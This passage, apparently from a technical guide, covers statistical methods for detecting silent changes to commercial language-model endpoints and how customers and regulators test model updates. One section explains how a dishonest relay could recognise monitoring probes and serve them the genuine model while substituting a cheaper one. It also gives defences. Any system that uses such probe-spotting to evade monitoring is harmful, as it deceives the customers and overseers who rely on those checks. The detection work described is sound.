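Chauvin and colleagues used this method in their 2025 study of 189 commercial endpoints. They sent requests every hour for more than four months, each time comparing the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They recorded a change when the statistic S exceeded 1.0 and was also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, calculated over 100 values.

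Both conditions are strict. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The laboratory tests detected much smaller changes, so the field study probably missed many real ones. The second condition filters out endpoints that are always erratic. If the statistic followed a bell curve, a value 12 standard deviations above the average would practically never occur by chance. But if the shape of the distribution is unknown, the only guarantee is that such a value occurs less than once in 145 tests.

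The 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, were on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, and counting each of those once lowers the rate to 0.82.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the study mostly covered such models. But the rate of change also differed. Endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which account for the three changes in closed models, had roughly 0.27 changes per endpoint-year, against 1.08 at the other seven providers. Nearly all the open-weight endpoints belonged to hosting companies that had not developed the models, so the difference may come from the hosts' engineering and have little to do with open weights. Either way, a customer who rents an open-weight model from a host cannot count on it being as stable as a downloaded copy.

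No list of true changes exists to check these results against. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the changes at the provider Chutes looks superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The figure of 0.86 is therefore best read as a rate of large, abrupt shifts in the response to the letter "x", some of which may not have mattered.

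### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from the output text alone. The method is to find prompts, called border inputs, on which the model's top two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied.

Tied prompts are useful because the temperature formula divides token scores by the temperature, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each comes up half the time at any temperature. An update then raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token comes up 51% of the time, and a tester would need thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it comes up 99.3% of the time, and a handful of requests is enough. For an ordinary prompt where one token scores clearly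 highest, a low temperature hides the change, because the model returns the same token before and after the update. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise for a small change goes to infinity for almost every tied prompt and to zero for prompts without a tie.

The method, B3IT, has two stages. The tester first sends many very short prompts at the lowest temperature, three times each, and looks for "border inputs", the prompts that produce more than one first token. On most of the endpoints examined, this took fewer than 1,500 requests per border input. The tester keeps five border inputs and records 50 answers to each. Each later check collects three answers to each of the five prompts, which takes 15 requests.

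In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. Three answers per prompt are too few for that rule, because if two tokens are still equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time, and the other token will seem to have disappeared. The researchers therefore average a distance between the old and new frequencies over the five prompts. For an evenly split prompt, this distance averages 0.25 if nothing has changed and is at least 0.5 if the endpoint now always gives the same token.

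On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Detection using log probabilities still performed slightly better than B3IT.

The researchers also checked 53 inexpensive commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting one only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. One matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two others, in the same DeepSeek model at two hosts, may reflect a similar replacement. The confirmed case shows that the method can detect the kind of substitution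 customers worry about.

Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the figure from the log probability study. The samples are too different to show an increase, because this one consisted of cheap endpoints and was monitored with a different method. With only eight events, a rate as low as 1.0 is also plausible.

B3IT has become harder to use since the experiments because it requires a temperature at or near zero, which GPT-6 Astra and the newest version of Anthropic's API no longer let customers choose. It also requires access to the first token the model produces, so the researchers could not use it on two Amazon endpoints for reasoning models, where the provider hid the reasoning. They found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. These prompts don't carry over from one model to another, so a tester may have to search for new ones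 after every real change.

### Fingerprints from fixed prompts

Other researchers avoid the search by sending every endpoint the same prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which makes 800 short requests, several for each prompt, every few hours. Software turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, these vectors form the endpoint's fingerprint.

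To compare two fingerprints, the system measures the distances between vectors for each prompt. If X and X′ are two earlier responses and Y and Y′ two current ones, the energy distance is

$$2E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

This is the same idea as the maximum mean discrepancy, with distances instead of similarities. The system adds up the values for all prompts, computes a p-value by shuffling, and accumulates the evidence from successive fingerprints. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

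Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they ran themselves. They changed its family, version, serving software or numerical precision during monitoring, and each time the next fingerprint revealed the change. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. In December 2025 the system flagged an endpoint at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. But when the researchers monitored the open model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra in November, nearly every new fingerprint counted as a change. So many alarms would be of little use to a customer, except as a reason to choose another host. The system detected no change when it monitored Kimi K2 at Moonshot, the model's developer.

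Models' habits when they pick a "random" number, letter or colour can also form the basis of a proper statistical test. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use them to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their test asks five questions of this kind 50 times each and compares the frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. It gets a p-value for each question and combines the five with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

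$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\big[(0.5-p_j)\pi\big]\right)$$

If one question gives 0.001 and the others give 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined value is about 0.005. A simple average would hide the one question on which the models clearly differ.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and detected most substitutions at the 0.05 level. Each test used 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 in total. A customer could use the same questions to compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Daily checks would cost about $1 to $18 a year. Given stored fingerprints of other models, the test can also suggest which one has replaced the original.

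### Testing every hour

A monitor repeats its test so often that even rare errors add up. An hourly test at the 0.05 level will give about 438 false alarms a year (5% of 8,760 tests) on a system that never changes. At that rate, the 42.8 endpoint-years in the log probability study would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. If successive tests share most of their data, as they did in that study, the false alarms cluster into fewer separate incidents, but each incident looks more convincing.

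The obvious correction, dividing the significance level by the number of tests, would prevent a monitor with ten responses on each side from ever raising an alarm, even if the vendor had replaced the model entirely. For a year of hourly tests at an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, each p-value would have to be below about 0.0000057. The smallest p-value an exact permutation test can produce here is about 0.000011, because there are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same statistic.

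In Li's experiments on drifting graders, the constantly repeated test that raised false alarms in most unchanged streams also went off too early in some streams that did change. On one dataset, it raised the alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs. A dashboard with such a test seems to detect problems quickly, but much of that speed comes from alarms that would have gone off without a change.

### A worked CUSUM chart

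*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring these models as online change-point detection, which means watching a stream of measurements and trying to notice a shift soon after it happens without too many false alarms. Factories had this problem long before language models existed. One of the classic tools is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations that would mean little on their own.

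Suppose the airline asks its assistant 100 new questions a day, drawn from a large stock. The assistant normally gets 10 wrong, with a standard deviation of 3, and the airline wants to know if the number rises to 13. Each day it adds the number of wrong answers, x, to a running total and subtracts 11.5, halfway between 10 and 13. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - 11.5)$$

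The airline investigates when the total exceeds 12, which is four standard deviations. Here the vendor makes the assistant worse on day 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 11 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 11 | 11.5 | 15 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 10. No single day's count would have justified an alarm, since an unchanged assistant gets 15 or more wrong on about 7% of days. The next table compares the chart with rules based on one day's count at a time, assuming the daily counts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

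| Rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to notice a rise to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| One day, 0.05 level | 20 | 4 |
| One day, stricter limit | about 340 | 25 |
| CUSUM, alarm above 12 | about 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, alarm above 15 | about 930 | 10 |

The CUSUM chart detects the change three times as fast as the stricter daily rule, with the same number of false alarms. It is less suited to sudden collapses, but any rule would catch those. It will still raise a false alarm eventually. It also requires knowing the normal error rate in advance. If the airline assumes 10% and the true rate is 11%, false alarms become much more common.

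### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Another family of methods limits the chance that a monitor will *ever* raise a false alarm. The tester keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and, after every observation, multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. For an assistant that normally gets 10% of questions wrong, the tester can double the score after a wrong answer and multiply it by 8/9 after a right one, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

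Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the probability of such a score ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A tester who raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 can therefore check it after every question and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The score is about 85 if 20 of the first 100 answers are wrong, and about 0.03 if 10 are wrong.

The same rule works for other kinds of monitoring. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a model's work step by step and applies the 1/α threshold to evidence that the task will fail. A threshold chosen from calibration data detects more failures, but it limits the false-alarm rate only with high probability, while the 1/α threshold strictly guarantees the limit.

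This protection makes late changes slower to detect. The score shrinks while the assistant is unchanged, and after 1,000 typical answers it is close to zero. If the error rate then doubles to 20%, the score needs about 900 more questions to reach 20, compared with about 70 from a fresh start. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, but for the same reason it cannot limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For an endpoint that may run unchanged for a year, limiting how often false alarms occur is probably more useful than limiting the chance that one ever occurs.

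Li compared an always-valid test with a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, an older method related to the CUSUM chart. Both controlled false alarms. The always-valid test detected a slight change in the grader in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page–Hinkley detector. The comparison used one set-up and one way of calibrating the Page–Hinkley detector, and the ranking could differ for a larger change or a longer stream.

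The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors of this family raised alarms in 135 of 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tried. The streams were not language model outputs, but monitors of language models face the same risk. For example, server load can vary with the time of day and shift the outputs slightly without any update. The paper recommends running the finished monitor on data known to be clean and counting its alarms. Nobody can be sure which data from a rented model are clean, so the best substitute is an open model run on the tester's own servers, although it will not reproduce all the disturbances of a busy commercial service.

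### What an alarm leaves open

A detected change may be harmless, or even an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints' outputs with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (an R² of 0.39, meaning that distance explained about two fifths of the variation in the accuracy difference). Some pairs had very different outputs but were about equally accurate. This problem is most common with the most sensitive methods, since a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will detect many changes that no customer would notice.

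An alarm also does not identify its cause. Miao and colleagues found that a slightly different system prompt or setting could make their test reject an endpoint that still served the right model, and that the effect varied greatly between models. A quantised copy, a new instruction and a different chip can all look alike from outside. The cause is known only in cases where a provider told someone, as Parasail and Together AI did. An alarm is a good reason to run a fuller evaluation or write to the vendor, but an accusation of fraud needs more evidence.

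A monitor's failure to detect a change is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Probes such as "x" or "pick a colour" never trigger a biology filter, so they cannot reveal that a vendor has loosened it or now sends flagged questions to another model. Methods that look only at the first token will miss a change that only makes answers shorter. An outside monitor can miss rare faults, such as the misrouting of 0.8% of requests at Anthropic, as easily as the vendor's own tests do.

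### Hidden probabilities and recognisable probes

Log probability tracking is the cheapest method, but most endpoints don't support it. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders have used them to work out confidential details of a model's design. Access can also disappear during a study. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token probes impossible there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

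A provider that wanted to deceive its customers could also look for the probes. Few real users send the single letter "x" every hour, so a dishonest relay could send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. It could also mix the two at random. If a share π of requests goes to the substitute, the tester sees the distribution

$$Q = (1-\pi)\,P + \pi\,P_{\text{sub}}$$

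When a provider sends only a fraction π of requests to a substitute model, the difference from the original model's output distribution P shrinks in proportion to π. The number of requests needed to detect the difference grows roughly with 1/π², so detecting a 10% substitution takes about a hundred times as many requests as detecting a complete one. Miao and colleagues can estimate π in simulations, as long as the provider chooses which requests to substitute at random and does not treat the probes differently.

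None of these studies found a provider treating probes differently. Chauvin and colleagues argue that doing so would risk more damage to a provider's reputation than an unannounced update would. That is plausible for a large developer but less so for an anonymous reseller. The best defence is to use probes that look like ordinary work. Whole-answer comparison can use a customer's own prompts, sent at irregular times from the customer's normal account, which a provider would find hard to separate from the rest of the traffic. This costs more than sending a single letter, but a customer who suspects deliberate substitution has a reason for paying more, because a cheating provider would spot single-letter probes first.

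## How customers can test updates before relying on them

After an alarm, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records needs to know whether the summaries still list allergies correctly. It needs tests built from its own tasks, because sending the letter "x" every hour doesn't show whether the summaries are correct. The hospital should decide in advance what to do if the system fails those tests.

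### Written requirements, grouped tests and gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part scheme for customers. "Production contracts" are written requirements for the model's behaviour, with measurable thresholds, rather than agreements with the vendor. A regression suite groups test prompts by the risk they represent and scores each group separately, so that gains in one group cannot hide losses in another. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the requirements and blocks the update if any group falls short.

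In one example, a customer tests updates to an assistant that writes code. The assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, including all the mandatory ones. All its output in JSON, a structured format that other programs read, must be valid, and a security audit must find no violations. If an update fails these checks, the customer can rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again. The checks can keep an update out only if the customer controls when to adopt it. If the vendor changes an endpoint that is already in use, the customer can test the update only after it has taken effect.

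The evidence for the scheme is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times by hand on seven Claude models through Anthropic's website. Authentication and SQL functions stayed stable, while structured output varied more. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its results in extra metadata. Grouping the tests did help locate the problem, but the paper gives no pass rates, so readers cannot check whether an overall score would have missed it.

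One SQL function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. The researchers take this as a sign of an unannounced change, but chance explains it equally well. A model that fails a check one time in five will pass three runs in a row 51% of the time.

Nobody used the gate to decide on a real update. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set thresholds by intuition and do not know how many runs are enough, how to tell whether a test set covers the important cases, or how much continuous testing would cost. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar gate in use over four weeks. That gate rejected the first two of 38 test runs because too few answers cited evidence, and passed the other 36. None of the builds it passed failed a later run, but it blocked nothing after the second run, so the results give little evidence of how well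 it catches bad builds.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six risks that a customer writing requirements from scratch can use as a checklist: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. Out-of-scope advice is easy to forget. For example, an assistant that explains a clinical research platform should decline to recommend a treatment, even if its recommendation would be correct.

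### Moving a prompt to a new model

Customers usually write their prompts by trial and error on one model, so a good prompt can perform worse after an update. Ma, Yang and Kästner studied this with five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023). They used four prompts to sort two sets of online comments into toxic and non-toxic, and compared each model with every newer one. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons.

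Many of those comparisons skip versions. When only consecutive releases are compared, updating the model lowered a prompt's accuracy in 16 of 32 cases. Accuracy is also a poor measure for one of the two sets, because 959 of its 1,000 comments were harmless. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have been more accurate on that set than every model and prompt in the study. Ma and colleagues found similar results with F1, which also penalises missed toxic comments, so the general finding probably holds for these models, though they are now long out of date.

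The study's advice on what to test has held up better. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt containing two examples. A customer should therefore keep its old prompts, because one that performed worse on the previous model may perform best on the next. The losses were also uneven. In the set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, toxic discussions made up only 43% of the data but accounted for 90% of the correct answers lost. Ma and colleagues recommend scoring such subsets separately, which resembles the later idea of grouping tests by risk.

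Later studies disagree about how much rewriting a prompt needs. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and guessed less at what the user meant, so the company spelled out its rules in its prompts, and the tests passed again.

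The return to 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers had rewritten the prompts to fix those same failures. They also built a set of 110 questions from real workloads, including rephrased questions and past failures, to test future model changes. A customer who does the same should reserve some questions for the final check.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team tried three ways of rewriting prompts for one candidate model: by hand, with Amazon's automatic tool, and with a research tool. No new prompt was clearly better on both test sets, and Amazon's version lowered estimated correctness by 3.3 points on one of them.

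Prompts tuned closely to one model seem to work less well on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that system prompts optimised for one model lowered another model's accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts that researchers had shortened for one model usually worked on five others, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five. A sensible approach, which Tursio follows, is to run the old prompts unchanged on the new model and then rewrite only those that fail.

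### What the gate should measure

An average score is a poor basis for deciding whether to adopt an update. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

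| Update | Test | Average change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
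| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

A check based on the average score would have passed the six cases in which the average rose, even though the models had become reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. These shares would probably be lower for routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail.

Running each question once is not enough to find the losses. When Xu and Wu picked one run per question at random, they saw a right answer turn wrong for only 87 of the 202 reliable losses. They also saw 88 apparent losses that were not reliable.

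The scoring rule should match the way the customer uses the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on instruction following under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scorer ignored small formatting differences. A program that reads the output would fail more often after this update, but a human reader would hardly notice.

If an AI model does the grading, its mistakes can hide a loss. Casey and colleagues had three people judge a sample of answers and compared their verdicts with several automatic graders'. On the company's own questions, the best grader approved 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. With t and f for these two rates and a for the true share of right answers, the grader's score is

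$$q = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

If the true share falls from 80% to 70%, this grader's score falls only from 79.9% to 74.6%. Dividing the score's drop by t − f, here 0.53, gives the true drop of ten percentage points. The correction also magnifies random error, so Casey and colleagues calculated intervals that allow for both the grader's mistakes and the small samples.

The customer must also decide whether to reject an update only when tests show it is worse, or whenever they fail to show it is better. Verint's written rule was to drop any model with a "measurable decrease" in correctness, but in practice the company dropped models that it could not show to be better. One was Google's Gemma 3, whose estimated change on the company's questions was +0.6 points, with a 90% interval from −4.8 to +6.0.

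A non-inferiority test, common in drug trials, is a compromise. The customer chooses a margin, the largest loss it could accept, and adopts the new version only if the interval excludes a larger loss. With a margin of five points, Gemma 3 would have passed on correctness. This rule suits most updates because it neither requires proof of improvement nor treats a small, inconclusive test as proof of safety.

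### A worked example: summaries in a hospital

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets language models work on patients' records in Stanford's hospital system. For each new automated task, the hospital builds a set of test records with answers that clinicians have checked. It reruns the set whenever a model is updated or retired, and staff add corrections from daily use.

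In a sample of 719 summaries that users requested, ChatEHR made an average of 0.73 claims per summary with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. If the hospital required perfect summaries, it would therefore have to reject every version, including the current one. Instead, it has to set a limit on how much worse a new version may be than the current one.

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day with a pinned model. It keeps 300 past records for testing and another 40 with details that no summary may omit, such as a severe allergy. The thresholds below are illustrative.

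| When | What the hospital runs | What leads to action |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Software checks of format, length, speed and source links on all summaries; a change-detection probe; a clinician's check of ten summaries | An alarm from the probe, or a rise in errors on a running chart, starts the tests in the next row |
| After a detected change | The 300 records once and the 40 critical ones five times each, compared with stored results | A confirmed new critical omission, or over 1% unreadable output, stops use of the changed system |
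| Before a new version | The same tests on both versions, then a trial on 10% of summaries for 48 hours | The hospital stays on the old version unless it can rule out a rise of 0.5 false claims per summary |
| During the trial and after adoption | The daily checks, with more summaries for the clinicians to read | A confirmed new critical omission, or over 1% unreadable output, sends all work back to the old version |

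The number of records follows from the 0.5 limit. If the number of false claims has a standard deviation σ of 3 and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between two versions' summaries of the same record, the hospital needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{0.5^2} \approx 280$$

records. A new version that is really no worse then has an 80% chance of passing. For rare dangers the same set is much weaker. If none of the 300 summaries contains a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten summaries a day, so doctors still have to check important facts in the record.

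The trial on live work follows *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which recommends applying a change to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling it back if results decline. In this hospital the trial covers 200 summaries. A fault that affects one summary in a hundred has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, but someone has to notice it. At Stanford about 5% of users gave feedback. If staff reported 5% of faulty summaries, the chance of at least one report would be under 10%, so the hospital should assign clinicians to read a sample.

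Detailed logs make it easier to repair the damage from a faulty version, because a hospital can use them to find everyone who received its summaries. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a record-search tool at the Duke University hospitals that logs each task with its user, patient and response. Scout's users have also saved 752 tasks for reuse, which would make a realistic starting point for a test set.

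Pooling results across tasks can expose a fault that is rare in any one of them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) gives an example in which discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each show only a few problems, but the combined results show that quality falls when the input exceeds a certain length.

The tests are inexpensive to run but take a lot of work to prepare. At Stanford's average of $0.16 per query, testing two versions on these records would cost about $160. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians spent 919 hours preparing scoring criteria for 823 cases to test Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into notes. After that, each new version cost about $3,600 to test. A hospital can avoid some of the preparation by using a ready-made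 scoring form, such as the one in *Development and validation of the provider documentation summarization quality instrument* (2025).

The hospital can reverse a planned update because the old pinned version is still running. If the vendor has changed something behind the pinned name, the hospital has no earlier version to return to. It then needs a second model that it has already tested, or staff who can write the summaries themselves.

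### Pinning or updating

Pinning a model version keeps test results relevant for longer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary tool at UC San Diego Health that used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 with one fixed prompt, so anyone evaluating it knew which model and prompt the results applied to. But the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, a small fraction of what later models accept.

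Customers who stay on an old version can miss large improvements. Four versions of Hyperscribe built on older models, including three with new prompts or output structures, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The next version used newer models and scored 94.7%. These results cover only one product, and its own developer did the scoring. The multicentre study *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* also found that newer models were better on average, but it found wide differences among models of the same period. It suggests freezing a version and re-evaluating before each upgrade.

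Customers who pin a model version can also skip releases, which may spare them some disruption. In Xu and Wu's mathematics test, answers became reliably worse on 6% of questions with GPT-5.5 and on 15% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who moved straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen reliably worse answers on only 5%, because some of the changes cancelled out. The totals were also lower for the direct move on the other two tests. Waiting therefore does not necessarily make the eventual update more disruptive, although three models from one vendor are a small sample.

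Pinning a model version doesn't prevent every change, as the misrouted Claude requests and the changes to Claude Code showed, and a pin lasts only until the vendor retires the model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how public software projects on GitHub coped with retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves to another model came after the shutdown date. But some of these projects were no longer in use, and only 40% of the late changes that coders checked were clearly repairs to working products.

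Some failures were not visible. One application caught the error from the retired model and identified every dog as a golden retriever. Only 4.5% of the change records mentioned any evaluation, so most developers apparently replaced the model without testing the new one. Applications that supported several vendors' models needed smaller repairs, but developers were no more likely to make them on time.

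For a tool with its own acceptance tests, pinning the version is the better default, provided the customer plans each move to a new one. The customer should start testing a successor when it comes out, without waiting for the old version's retirement notice, and move early if the old version has a safety fault or the new one is clearly better.

### Notice, change logs and overlap

If a hospital needs two weeks to test a successor model, four to fix prompts and retest, and two for a staged introduction, the switch takes 56 days. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice. Longer notice seems to help. Kim found that with a year's notice, 14% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API were late, compared with 79% to 98% of moves away from Claude models with 60 to 114 days' notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by about 60%.

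That figure is uncertain because it rests on 13 retirements and the Assistants API was unusual. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. After six months' notice for one GPT-4 preview model, 97% of moves were still late. Kim suggests vendors put a warning in the model's responses, where the running software can detect it, because an email may go to a contractor who has left.

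Advance notice of an update helps customers test it only if the old and new versions are both available during the notice period. A customer with bargaining power should ask for a guaranteed overlap, a dated log of changes, and an error message when a request goes to a retired version, instead of silent redirection to another model.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has tried to write such terms into its contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *AI for Government* (2026) that GSA's March 2026 draft covered change management and performance standards and would have overridden vendors' own terms. After industry objected strongly, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. According to PubKGroup (2026), it requires advance notice of material changes and gives the government the right to evaluate systems and have faults corrected. The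 obligations also extend to relevant subcontractors, which matters when an agency buys an application from a company that rents the model from another. Comments closed on 3 August.

The value of such a clause depends on what counts as "material". OpenAI, for instance, thought the sycophantic GPT-4o update was too subtle to announce. A safer contract would list the parts whose changes the vendor must report, including the model, system prompts, filters and default settings.

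## Official approval of systems that keep changing

Regulators have to decide how far a product can change before its approval no longer covers it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, long avoided this problem by approving only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain its software had to apply again. The FDA now allows some changes under the original approval if the manufacturer described them in advance, and the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach.

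### Change-control plans for medical devices

In the US, a manufacturer can submit a change-control plan with its application for a device, setting out which changes it may make later. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, issued final guidance in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact.

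Manufacturers can use a plan on any of the FDA's three main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes it describes without applying again, but other significant changes still need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the guidance that helps manufacturers work out which changes need one.

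ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in 2018, illustrates what a plan might contain. The software examines brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery, a cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist if it finds any. It flagged 87% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 89% of the scans without one (its specificity). *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) lists changes the manufacturer might want to make, such as training on more scans or adding data from patients' health records. The plan below is invented, since the FDA was still approving only locked algorithms in 2018.

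| Part of the plan | What it might contain for ContaCT |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining the same model on more scans of the same type |
| Methods | A test of each new version on 980 scans with a blockage and 980 without; release only if the test rules out a loss of more than 2 points in sensitivity or specificity |
| Impact assessment | The harm from missed blockages and false alarms, and the patients or scanners for which a retrained model might do worse |

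The number of scans comes from the formula for testing two versions on the same items. If the versions disagree on 5% of scans and are really equally good, the manufacturer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} = 980$$

scans of each kind for an 80% chance of passing on that measure. Blockages are much rarer than clear scans, so most of the work lies in finding 980 of them with a confirmed diagnosis. The manufacturer also shouldn't reuse the same scans for every release, because it could gradually fit the software to the test. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each proposed version only on data collected afterwards.

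This plan would not cover a version that looks for bleeding instead of blockages. The FDA approves software for a particular population, disease and use, so a new disease needs a new submission. Adding data from health records is less clear-cut. The manufacturer could describe the change in advance, but Feng and colleagues warn that such data need special care because hospitals change how they keep records over time, including which details they leave out.

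Change-control plans suit manufacturers that train their own models. If a device depends on a vendor's language model, the vendor can change the model in ways that no plan describes. The manufacturer could pin a version and plan for one type of change, the move to a successor when the vendor retires that version. But it would need to finish the tests within the vendor's notice period, which may be only 60 days, and watch for changes to the model that the vendor makes under the same version name.

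### How small losses add up

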